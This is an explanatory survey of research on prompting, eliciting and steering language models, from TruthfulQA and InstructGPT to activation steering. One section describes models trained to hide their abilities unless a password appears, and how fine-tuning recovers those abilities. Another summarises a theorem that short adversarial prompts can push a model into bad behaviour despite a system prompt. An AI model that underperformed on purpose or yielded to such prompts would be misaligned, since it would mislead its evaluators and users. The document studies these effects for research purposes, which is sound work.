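Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested whether a prompt could get GPT-3 to stop repeating common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They selected 437 of these by trying questions on GPT-3 and dropping the ones it consistently got right, so GPT-3's scores are a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary questions.

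An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

This was the highest truth score of any model and prompt tested, but more than a third of GPT-3's answers were true only because they said nothing useful. Different prompts changed how often its answers were true but had no significant effect on how often they were both true and informative. The request for truth thus seems to have worked mainly by replacing false answers with non-answers. It did not elicit many correct answers that the usual prompt had missed. Replacing false answers is still useful, since they can mislead people.

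Larger models were generally less truthful, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the failures either. Asked about the mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest answered that breaking it brings seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. A model that predicts human text more accurately will also predict the superstitions in it more accurately. It may also contain the correct answer, but Lin and colleagues note that this is hard to establish when the model doesn't give that answer.

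### Training as a test

To find out how well training reveals a hidden ability, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training capable models to give strong answers when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One programming model with 7 billion parameters, for example, wrote code like a poor model with 1 billion unless the prompt included the password. Someone who tested it with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it could barely program.

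The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programs or solutions to maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of it. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so this recovery shows that the ability was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, including some hidden behind different passwords.

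Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama but did not regain their full ability, however many examples they saw. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for its better attempts often recovered most of the ability. This works only if the model sometimes does well by chance, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

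A failure that persists after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is therefore much stronger evidence of a real limit than a failed prompt. This method is weakest on tasks that no person can demonstrate, which are also the tasks where a hidden ability could matter most. The locks were also artificial. An ability that a model hides for some other reason might be harder to recover, although models locked from the start of training gave broadly similar results.

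Success after training can also mislead, because the training may have taught the model the task. If a model needs 100,000 examples to learn a task, it may have lacked the ability before, so the number of examples needed is part of the evidence.

### Nonsense questions in current models

A benchmark called *BullshitBench* now gives models nonsense questions like Lacker's, without warning them, and records whether they object. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* reported that the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly objected to 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

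Arena, a site that compares AI models, concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that this ability does not come from size alone. Most models from companies other than Anthropic got worse at detecting nonsense when they reasoned more before answering. However, all 100 questions in the test are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would get full marks. Davis's question about Dutch paintings and hot dog stands would be a useful addition to the test.

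## Is there a prompt for every output?

Even if many prompts fail to produce an output, another might work. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots, provides a way to study all possible prompts at once. It describes a system by its state, the inputs an operator can choose, and the outputs that follow. The *reachable set* contains every output that some choice of inputs can produce from a given starting state. For example, if it is 15°C outside, a heater can bring a room to 20°C but not to 10°C, at any setting. A system is *controllable* if an operator can produce any output from any starting state.

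For a language model, the state is the text already in the context, the input is the text that a user adds, and the output is what the model writes next. When the model samples at a temperature of 1, every token has some probability of coming next, so any text could follow any prompt by chance. A useful definition of when a prompt produces an output therefore needs a minimum probability.

### Any meaning, with probability near one

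In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a *meaning* as a class of equivalent sentences, so "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" can have the same meaning. They exclude gibberish by considering only sentences that people have posted online or could assemble from pieces of online text. They call a model controllable if, for every such meaning, some prompt leads the model to express it with probability close to one within a limited number of steps.

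Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable. If so, a skilled adversary could steer it into any state, but its designers could also steer it away from states they want to avoid. Their argument postulates that a well-trained model effectively pairs each meaning with exactly one meaning that leads to it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it already gives every meaning something that leads to it. They accept that their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls those assumptions strong and adds that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

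The definition also allows a trivial solution, because the prompt can contain the output. An instruction-trained model will usually repeat a sentence when asked to. A prompt for a new story may exist, but if the only one that works contains the story, the user still has to write it.

### Choosing the next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked a narrower question that they could test. They took a passage that the user can't change and put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. A target token is reachable if some prompt of that length makes it the most likely next token after the passage. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection of passages and targets if

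Pr(target not reachable with k tokens) ≤ ε

For example, if k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer exists for at least 97% of the pairs.

The researchers ran a computer search for such prompts on Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, using passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the results for prompts of up to ten tokens.

| Target | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | over 97% |
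| One of the model's own 75 likeliest next tokens | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon 7B only) | 46% |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. This is consistent with the probability bound on rare text, because such prompts are rare. For the targets in the last row that the search reached, the required prompt length was almost unrelated to the token's initial probability. A token's low probability after one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how likely other prompts can make it.

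The percentages are minimums, because many of the targets that the search missed may have prompts that it didn't find.

### A limit for one layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. At each position in the text, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the tokens. Suppose a user wants a particular vector as the result. The fixed passage alone gives some other vector, part of which is at right angles to the target. The prompt has to cancel this off-target part, and each of its tokens can contribute only a limited amount. The target is therefore unreachable if, at any position i,

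‖off-target partᵢ‖ > k × γᵢ

The bars stand for the length of the vector, and γᵢ is the limit per prompt token:

γᵢ = (eᵃ / gᵢ) × σ_v × M_u, where a = σ_q × σ_key × M_u × M_x / √d

The three σ terms are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest vectors in the prompt and the fixed passage, and d is the number of dimensions in a key vector. The term gᵢ is the sum of the unscaled attention weights between position i and the tokens of the passage.

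The prompt's possible influence grows in proportion to its length. If the off-target part has length 3 and γ is 0.5, for instance, no prompt of fewer than six tokens can work. A longer passage adds terms to g, which lowers the limit on each prompt token's influence.

The bound can show that an output is unreachable, but it can't show that one is reachable. Because a is an exponent, γ may be so large that the bound rules out nothing. A complete model has many layers, with other components between them, so the theorem doesn't identify any word that a real model can't produce.

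### From one token to a page

Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts but only 65,536 possible next tokens. It is not very surprising, then, that many of those tokens have a prompt that produces them. But there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible pages of 500 tokens. At a temperature of zero, each prompt produces only one page, so ten-token prompts can produce at most 10⁴⁸ of those pages, a tiny fraction of the total.

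Most of those pages are gibberish, and users rarely want one exact page. They want a property, such as formality, that a huge number of pages share. This makes the target much larger, but the property has to last to the end of the page. Bhargava and colleagues checked only the first token after the passage. The model then continues from the prompt, the passage and that token, and the search did not favour prompts that lead to a good second sentence. Even the first token isn't guaranteed, because the most likely of 65,536 tokens can have a probability of only 5%, and it would then appear one time in 20 at a temperature of 1.

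The prompts may also be unreadable. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search repeatedly used the model's internal numbers to estimate which token swaps would make the target more likely, each time starting from the improved prompt. Nothing in the search favored grammatical prompts, and almost all ten-token strings are nonsense. The document-type formula is of little use for such strings because they don't resemble any type of document. Soatto and colleagues excluded gibberish partly because they could not predict what a model would do with it.

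Someone writing prompts by hand would almost never find one of these strings. The researchers also searched separately for each pair of passage and target, so a string that works in front of one passage may fail in front of another.

### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can put bad behaviour beyond the reach of every prompt. They model a language model as a mixture of a component that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

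P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

Here w is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. This is the document-type formula with two types.

The theorem has two main conditions. The bad component must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and its sentences must remain distinguishable from those of the good component. The symbol β is the minimum evidence that a typical bad sentence provides, so each one in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly e^β. Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad level, and its length in sentences is

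[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

If w is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values of w and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and returning the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

They also proved that a system prompt gives only limited protection. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the amount of text an adversary needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt but stays finite. In a conversation, the adversary also has to outweigh the model's own good replies, because each refusal is evidence for the good component.

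The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used text the copy generated as the prompt. The original model became disagreeable after a few sentences of this text, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The main objection is that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper's abstract extends it to any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, "within the limits of this framework". Outside those limits it is false. If a model ignores its prompt and writes an insult 1% of the time, the insults are possible and easy to recognise, yet no prompt can make them more frequent. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs a part that stays bad whatever comes before it. Once a model has such a part and updates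 that part's weight by Bayes' rule, the conclusion follows almost at once.

Real models may not work like this. A model could disregard some sentences in its context, or switch from one character to another in the middle of a text. Training could teach it to respond to hostile text with a refusal. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how closely real models resemble their mixture to future work. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long answer. The Llama experiment shows that the predicted drift can happen, but not that it can happen for every behaviour in every model.

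The calculation would be the same if the unusual component were a good one, as with Gwern's Hemingway parody, but the theorem does not apply if the model has no such component.

### Measuring what ordinary requests can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests readable requests instead of searching for the best possible string. Each request specifies a value for some property, such as a story that is 25% formal, and a program measures the result. If the value is wrong, an automatic reply gives the model its score and asks it to try again, for up to five turns. In an example from the published version, the user asks for a string of five characters. The model outputs "A string", which has eight, then "Cake", which has four, and finally "Cakes".

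To estimate the reachable set from one starting text, the researchers divide the range of values into N bins and collect m outputs from randomly chosen requests. They disregard bins that would receive less than a share p of all outputs. If a bin's share is at least p, the chance that all m outputs miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, they need at least N outputs and

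m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

It takes 104 outputs with ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, which used 10,000 of the model's responses to approximate the true distribution, about 40 outputs would have been enough.

The guarantee applies to any model, because the proof uses only the counts. But it covers only the requests that the researchers chose to sample. A value is "unreachable" here if fewer than 5% of those requests led to it, and a cleverer prompt might still produce it. Counting a value that turns up once in 1,000 outputs as reachable would require about 5,300 outputs by the same formula.

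For controllability, the researchers repeat the process from many starting texts, here conversation openers written by another model. To find the values that can be reached from at least 90% of starting texts, they keep only the bins reached from every text in the sample, which needs at least 57 texts with their settings. If the reachable sets are accurate, a value that can be reached from fewer than 90% of texts has less than a 0.25% chance (0.9⁵⁷) of being reached from all 57. The second guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the final set contains very little that doesn't belong.

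This rule can also discard values that belong. A value that can be reached from 95% of starting texts meets the 90% requirement, but has only about a 5% chance of being reachable from all 57 texts. This example contradicts the paper's claim that its estimate has no such omissions. A finding that a model is not controllable may therefore come from one or two awkward starting texts.

### How fragile control proved

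The main test asked SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B for text at formality levels from 0% to 100%, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With no examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable within five turns, and all were biased towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not. Five examples and a single turn worked better for Qwen and Gemma than five turns of feedback with no examples, but the feedback helped SmolLM3 more.

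Success on one property did not predict success on another. Gemma could cover the whole range of formality but wasn't fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number, a task Qwen handled perfectly. But when asked for sentences with an average word length between two and ten letters, Qwen could be controlled over only 7% of the range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3 and 61% for Gemma. Qwen often gave stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

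The word-length test was harsh, since few people could write a sentence averaging nine letters a word on request. The prompt also gave the wrong average for one of its five examples, listing "Stop redistribution!" at ten letters a word instead of nine.

Control of formality improved with size across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But with no examples in the prompt, even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for choosing a formality at random. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* notes that the researchers tested no leading models, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. The percentages therefore don't apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

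A model can also cover the whole range of outputs without following requests. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level from none to full, so they counted as controllable, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A random-number generator would also pass this controllability test, since it eventually produces every value from every starting point. The researchers therefore separately report how closely the output follows the request, which is a more useful measure for someone writing a prompt.

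### One prompt for many inputs

A model is controllable if, for every starting text, some prompt produces the desired output. That prompt can differ from text to text, but a chatbot developer needs one prompt that works for every text users might send. Suppose one system prompt keeps a model polite after friendly messages but not after hostile ones, and another does the opposite. A polite answer is then reachable after any message, but neither prompt is enough, because the developer has to choose one before the messages arrive. None of these four papers shows that a single prompt can work for all inputs.

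Feedback avoids part of this problem, because the user can choose the next input after seeing the previous output. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that reliable behaviour requires this kind of correction while a model runs. They point out that engineers have long controlled machines they could not fully describe, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting the errors. A user does something similar by reading a draft and asking for a less formal one.

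This works if the user can measure the error and the model responds to the correction in proportion. In one of Cheng and colleagues' conversations, Qwen3 4B was asked for 25.65% formality and first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After being told that this was too informal, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. An ordinary user doesn't have these scores. In another conversation, the target was 96.31% and the first answer scored 99.72%, which was within the study's tolerance, but the feedback barely reduced the error. Qwen wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", changed the ending to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and then went back to "at once".

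## Was this an alignment problem, and did training solve it?

A user who corrects one draft after another is working around a gap between what a model can write and what it does write. In July 2020 John Wentworth, who also made the ceiling argument, called this gap an alignment problem and predicted that it would become the main limit on what people could get out of models like GPT-3.

Wentworth's example was addition. GPT-3 could add small numbers, but it often failed to until the prompt included a few solved sums. He called this the "quintessential alignment problem" because the hard part was turning what a person wants into a specification the system can use. For GPT-3, that specification was the prompt, and a good prompt was one that a human author would probably have continued with what the user wanted.

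John Maxwell, the commenter who had suggested prompts in the form of press releases, worried that "the alignment problem" would become a name for any difference between a current system and an ideal one. Wentworth's definition avoids this by excluding any failure that better text prediction would fix. He was fairly sure that GPT-3 could not do long addition at all, so he counted that as a limit of capability. Better prediction might not fix its trouble with small sums, because even a perfect imitator of human writing might follow a bare sum with another sum instead of its answer.

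Wentworth thought capability was still the bigger obstacle in 2020. But developers could improve capability by making models larger, and nobody had a comparable plan for improving prompts. He expected people to make money from better prompts soon, mostly through ad hoc tricks, and to need more robust methods later.

Rohin Shah, who summarised AI safety research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that GPT-3 wouldn't necessarily do a task it was capable of. He called the general point clearly correct and expected much more work on prompt design.

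### A few months of work, or a deeper problem?

Maxwell thought this was ordinary learning from examples under a grander name. People were putting solved examples into a prompt only because OpenAI's service did nothing but continue text. OpenAI could instead build a service that took input-output pairs and predicted the output for a new input. He expected this service, with user feedback on which predictions were right, to beat anything prompts could achieve. He guessed that "a few months of dedicated work" would probably be enough.

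Wentworth replied that examples make a bad interface. Programmers already had good tools for problems they could easily state as input-output pairs, and the interesting problems were the ones they couldn't easily state that way. Maxwell suggested training a model to turn the description of a program into its code. Wentworth pointed out that human programmers who work from a full specification without feedback often build the wrong thing. Maxwell answered that this is a problem because programmers are slow and expensive. If a model writes the program almost for free, the user can read it, change the description and try again.

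Their deeper disagreement was about human values. Wentworth accepted that a good enough predictor would contain information about what people value, since it would need that information to predict them, but he doubted that anyone could reliably locate it. Maxwell compared this with teaching a network to recognize koalas. A network that can already tell many other animals apart has useful features for fur and ears, so a little more training on marsupials will teach it the new category. He thought locating human values might be harder, but only in degree.

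Wentworth accepted that and said koalas had the same problem. The training data are pictures that someone has labelled, so the most accurate predictions come from modelling how that person labels them, including their mistakes. "Koala" and "picture that the labeller calls a koala" are different categories wherever the labeller is wrong.

More data may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers and approve of 50 that are wrong but sound convincing. A model that predicts which answers are right would fail to match 50 of the ratings, while one that predicts which answers raters approve of could match all 1,000. If raters keep falling for the same kind of answer, each new batch of ratings adds evidence for the second model. More ratings would help if the mistakes were random, because neither model could predict them and they would average out.

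Maxwell proposed keeping several models that all fit the data and asking people about the cases where those models disagree. This works when the data leave open what people want. Wentworth objected that the data do determine an answer, and that it is the wrong one.

Late in the discussion, Wentworth admitted that he had not distinguished the short term from the long term carefully enough. He was mainly thinking about far more powerful systems, and Maxwell's methods might work for a while on a system as weak as GPT-3. Maxwell's forecast could therefore come true without refuting Wentworth's argument.

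### What would replace the prompt?

Another commenter in the discussion quoted Nick Cammarata, who thought people should program a model by changing its hidden layers, the internal stages of its computation, and that prompts were "a stand-in until we can". The commenter guessed that OpenAI would find a much better way to control GPT-3 within a year. Wentworth also expected some new tricks within about that time.

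However, he saw a drawback in changing the hidden layers, because they differ in every new model and users would have to start again each time. A prompt depends mainly on how people write, so it should work on the next model too. Another commenter expected a range of methods, from prompts, which anyone can write, to fine-tuning, where a program can optimise the result. Methods in between might use one model to turn an ordinary request into a better prompt for a second model, or into changes to the second model's internal numbers.

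### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that researchers should treat this gap as practice for controlling more powerful AI. Her example was health advice. GPT-3's training text covered a huge range of symptoms and remedies, so it might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. She called models like this "narrowly superhuman", meaning they could outdo some group of people at some task.

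Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple program can score an answer. The board game Go does not count, because its rules determine who has won. Her closest existing example was an OpenAI project that used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones people had written for their own posts. But when the researchers optimised too hard for the predicted ratings, the summaries became strange and repetitive.

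She also suggested a way to study what happens when a model outdoes the people who train it. She called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Researchers first train a coding model with feedback from expert programmers. They then look for a way for people who can't program to train a model equally well, perhaps by dividing the problem among themselves or using other models to explain the code. The experts take no part in this second round of training, but researchers compare the result with the model the experts helped train.

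Wentworth liked sandwiching best of Cotra's ideas but gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve it across different fields without major conceptual progress. He compared it to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a lawyer will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Cotra replied that few people had tried, so nobody yet knew how hard the problem was.

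Wentworth was much more negative about projects that judge success only by human feedback, because their outputs are optimised to look good to people and will make impressive demonstrations whether or not they are good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, though she expected solving the sandwich problem to impress researchers more. Another commenter objected that sandwiching does not suit moral questions. If the raters oppose abortion and the experts support it, their disagreement doesn't show that either group needs correcting.

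### One long prompt, trained into the model

The simplest way to spare users from writing prompts is for the developer to write a very good one. Askell, Bai and colleagues tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt was 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before anyone had designed the tests.

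"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tested whether a prompt containing 14 sample conversations could make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. The test had about 200 items, in each of which a model chose the better of two replies. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models improved more. It helped even on the items about harm, although the assistant in the sample conversations never refuses a dangerous request. The prompt seems to have suggested a kind of character, and the larger models were better at inferring how that character would behave in new situations.

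The prompt also made the models' text less toxic. Larger models were more toxic than smaller ones without the prompt, but the trend seemed to reverse with it. A short request for respect had hardly any effect on GPT-3, but the prompt's fourteen conversations are much stronger evidence about the author of a text than one polite sentence. Askell and colleagues point out, however, that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity can reduce it much more.

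Small models wrote worse programs with the prompt, perhaps because it confused them, while the two largest wrote better ones. The prompt's length was another drawback. At the usual ratio of words to tokens, its 4,600 words come to about 6,000 tokens, which is three times GPT-3's context window and most of these models' 8,192-token window.

Askell and colleagues therefore trained the prompt's effect into the model. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would not do this, as they showed with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list teaches a model that such lists are common, but does not make it likely to start a new document with 64.

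Their method, *context distillation*, uses two copies of the model. One reads the prompt C before each text X, and the other reads only X. Training changes the second copy to reduce

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_new(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, p_new is the copy in training, and KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose a reply can only be polite or rude, and the original model gives a polite one a probability of 80% with the prompt and 30% without it. The loss starts at

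0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

and reaches zero when the copy gives the polite reply 80% with no prompt at all. The text X can come from the original training data, so nobody has to write more examples.

The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, but not all. People who talked to both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence. The distilled model has the advantage that its instructions can't drop out of the context in a long conversation.

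Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have serious limits as a method of alignment. Their main concern was honesty. A prompt can lead a model to imitate someone who sounds honest, but such a person might offer to book a flight, which the model cannot do. To be honest about its own abilities, the model needs information that it can't get by imitating people.

### Eighty answers

A developer can also teach a model particular positions with surprisingly little text. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 at OpenAI on 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive subjects, such as health, injustice and terrorism, and set out a position on each. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words that agreed with those positions. For example, the answer to "What makes a person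 beautiful?" says that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

Most of the 80 questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. Only ten addressed weaknesses the researchers had found in the model. They tested the trained model on 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close match in the training set. Three raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it.

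The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals, and the gain was largest in the biggest models. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison also trained models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The toxicity of these models fell between that of the original and fine-tuned models, so good writing helped, but less than answers written for the purpose. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within one percentage point of the original.

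Eighty answers of at most 340 words come to no more than about 27,000 words, a tiny amount compared with GPT-3's original training text. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the fine-tuned model was drawing on similar text it had already learned from. If so, the 80 answers worked somewhat like a few-shot prompt, steering the model toward patterns it already had. The researchers also note that the method could support nearly any position, so its success is not evidence that the chosen positions are good.

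The training also had unintended effects. The top word that the largest models used to describe Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". The researchers tested the intended positions only in questions and answers, so their results don't show whether the models would express the same positions in a story or a long conversation.

### How InstructGPT learned to follow requests

Neither method taught GPT-3 to carry out whatever a customer might ask. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that if asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. To address this, OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps.

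First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They made up most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers of OpenAI's service. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

The second step was to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers is efficient because it settles 36 pairs at once. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the contractors' choices through the formula

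p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a contractor prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In the third step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without any human help. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusted the model to increase

r(x, y) − β × log[p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

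where x is the prompt, y the answer, and p_start the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model, and β sets its strength. It limits the problem seen with the Reddit summaries, where optimising too hard for a predicted rating produced strange text. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because the model had otherwise become worse at some academic tests.

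If we ignore that extra text, the ideal result of the third step has a simple form:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the model from the first step gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10%, the good answer scores two points more, and β is 0.5. The good answer's odds then increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 86%. A prompt also multiplies the odds of different answers, but only to the extent that its words are evidence for one kind of document over another. The multiplier in this training comes from people's judgments, so it can raise the odds of an answer that writers seldom give.

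### What the raters preferred

OpenAI's contractors compared InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also had a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions. A second group of raters, who had not produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

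The reward model's formula gives a rough idea of how much the few-shot prompt achieved. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points, and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, a lead of 0.90. The prompt therefore closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, assuming that a single scale describes the raters' taste. In 2020, someone who knew what to write in a prompt could get a good part of what training later provided, but the prompt used up context.

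People preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 was much better at predicting text but less useful to people who made a request. By Wentworth's definition, this is good evidence that GPT-3 had an alignment problem, since greater predictive power had not solved it.

Maxwell could point to the same experiment, in which imitating the contractors' answers, the first of the three steps, was already enough to beat GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt. This step was ordinary learning from examples, but the examples had to show what customers wanted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from academic datasets made it only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Fine-tuning it on thirteen thousand prompts with answers written for the purpose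 worked better.

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggests that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with a prompt. The small amount of computation doesn't prove this, but it fits with other evidence. For example, InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its extra training.

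InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When a task required it to use only the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It sometimes accepted false premises and had trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Leike told Kahn that it would "still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic".

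The forecast of a better interface within a year was correct. OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its service in January 2021, six months after the discussion, and made InstructGPT the default a year later. Maxwell's estimate of a few months was also close, though the solution required contractors, a reward model and reinforcement learning, not just a new way to enter examples. Customers also got fine-tuning, but the prompt remained the main interface because training had made it much easier to use.

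### Programming the hidden layers

Cammarata's idea became the research field of activation steering. A common method starts by running the same questions through a model twice, once with a prompt for a style and once without. At a chosen layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers average the difference between the two runs:

direction = average of (numbers with the style prompt − numbers without it)

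They then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it answers new questions. The model should write in that style even though its prompt doesn't mention style.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, built the change permanently into the model. They computed each direction from 10,000 instructions. For a direction r of length one, they replaced every matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of numbers with

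W′ = W + α × r × rᵀ × W

The edit multiplies the part of the output along r by 1 + α and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. With a minus sign instead and α = 1, it removes the part along r.

They compared this with a system prompt and with a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B across eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap. GPT-4 judged whether each answer had the style and rated its general quality on a scale where GPT-4's own answers were set at 10.

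| Method | Answers in the style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 7.71 |
| Edited model | 95% | 7.13 |
| Edited model with fine-tuning | 96% | 7.95 |

Xu and Sheng write that their edit produces the style far more consistently than a system prompt, but in this table the prompt is slightly ahead. The edit did better with mixed styles. The system prompt succeeded 75% of the time, while the edited model reached 95% for pessimistic poetry and 92% for poetry with emoji. In the October 2026 tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, steering also beat prompts when models had to follow two requests at once.

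The strength of the edit also needs careful tuning. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 only 45% of answers had the style. The method can't replace prompts entirely, because the direction comes from the model's response to a prompt that describes the style in words.

Researchers also look for directions without starting from a prompt. They train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so that they can find the one they want and turn it up. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that even simple baselines, including prompting, outperformed sparse autoencoders.

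Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark underestimated the method. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. As they acknowledge, this is a partial rebuttal. Coming close to LoRA also doesn't show that the method beats a good prompt.

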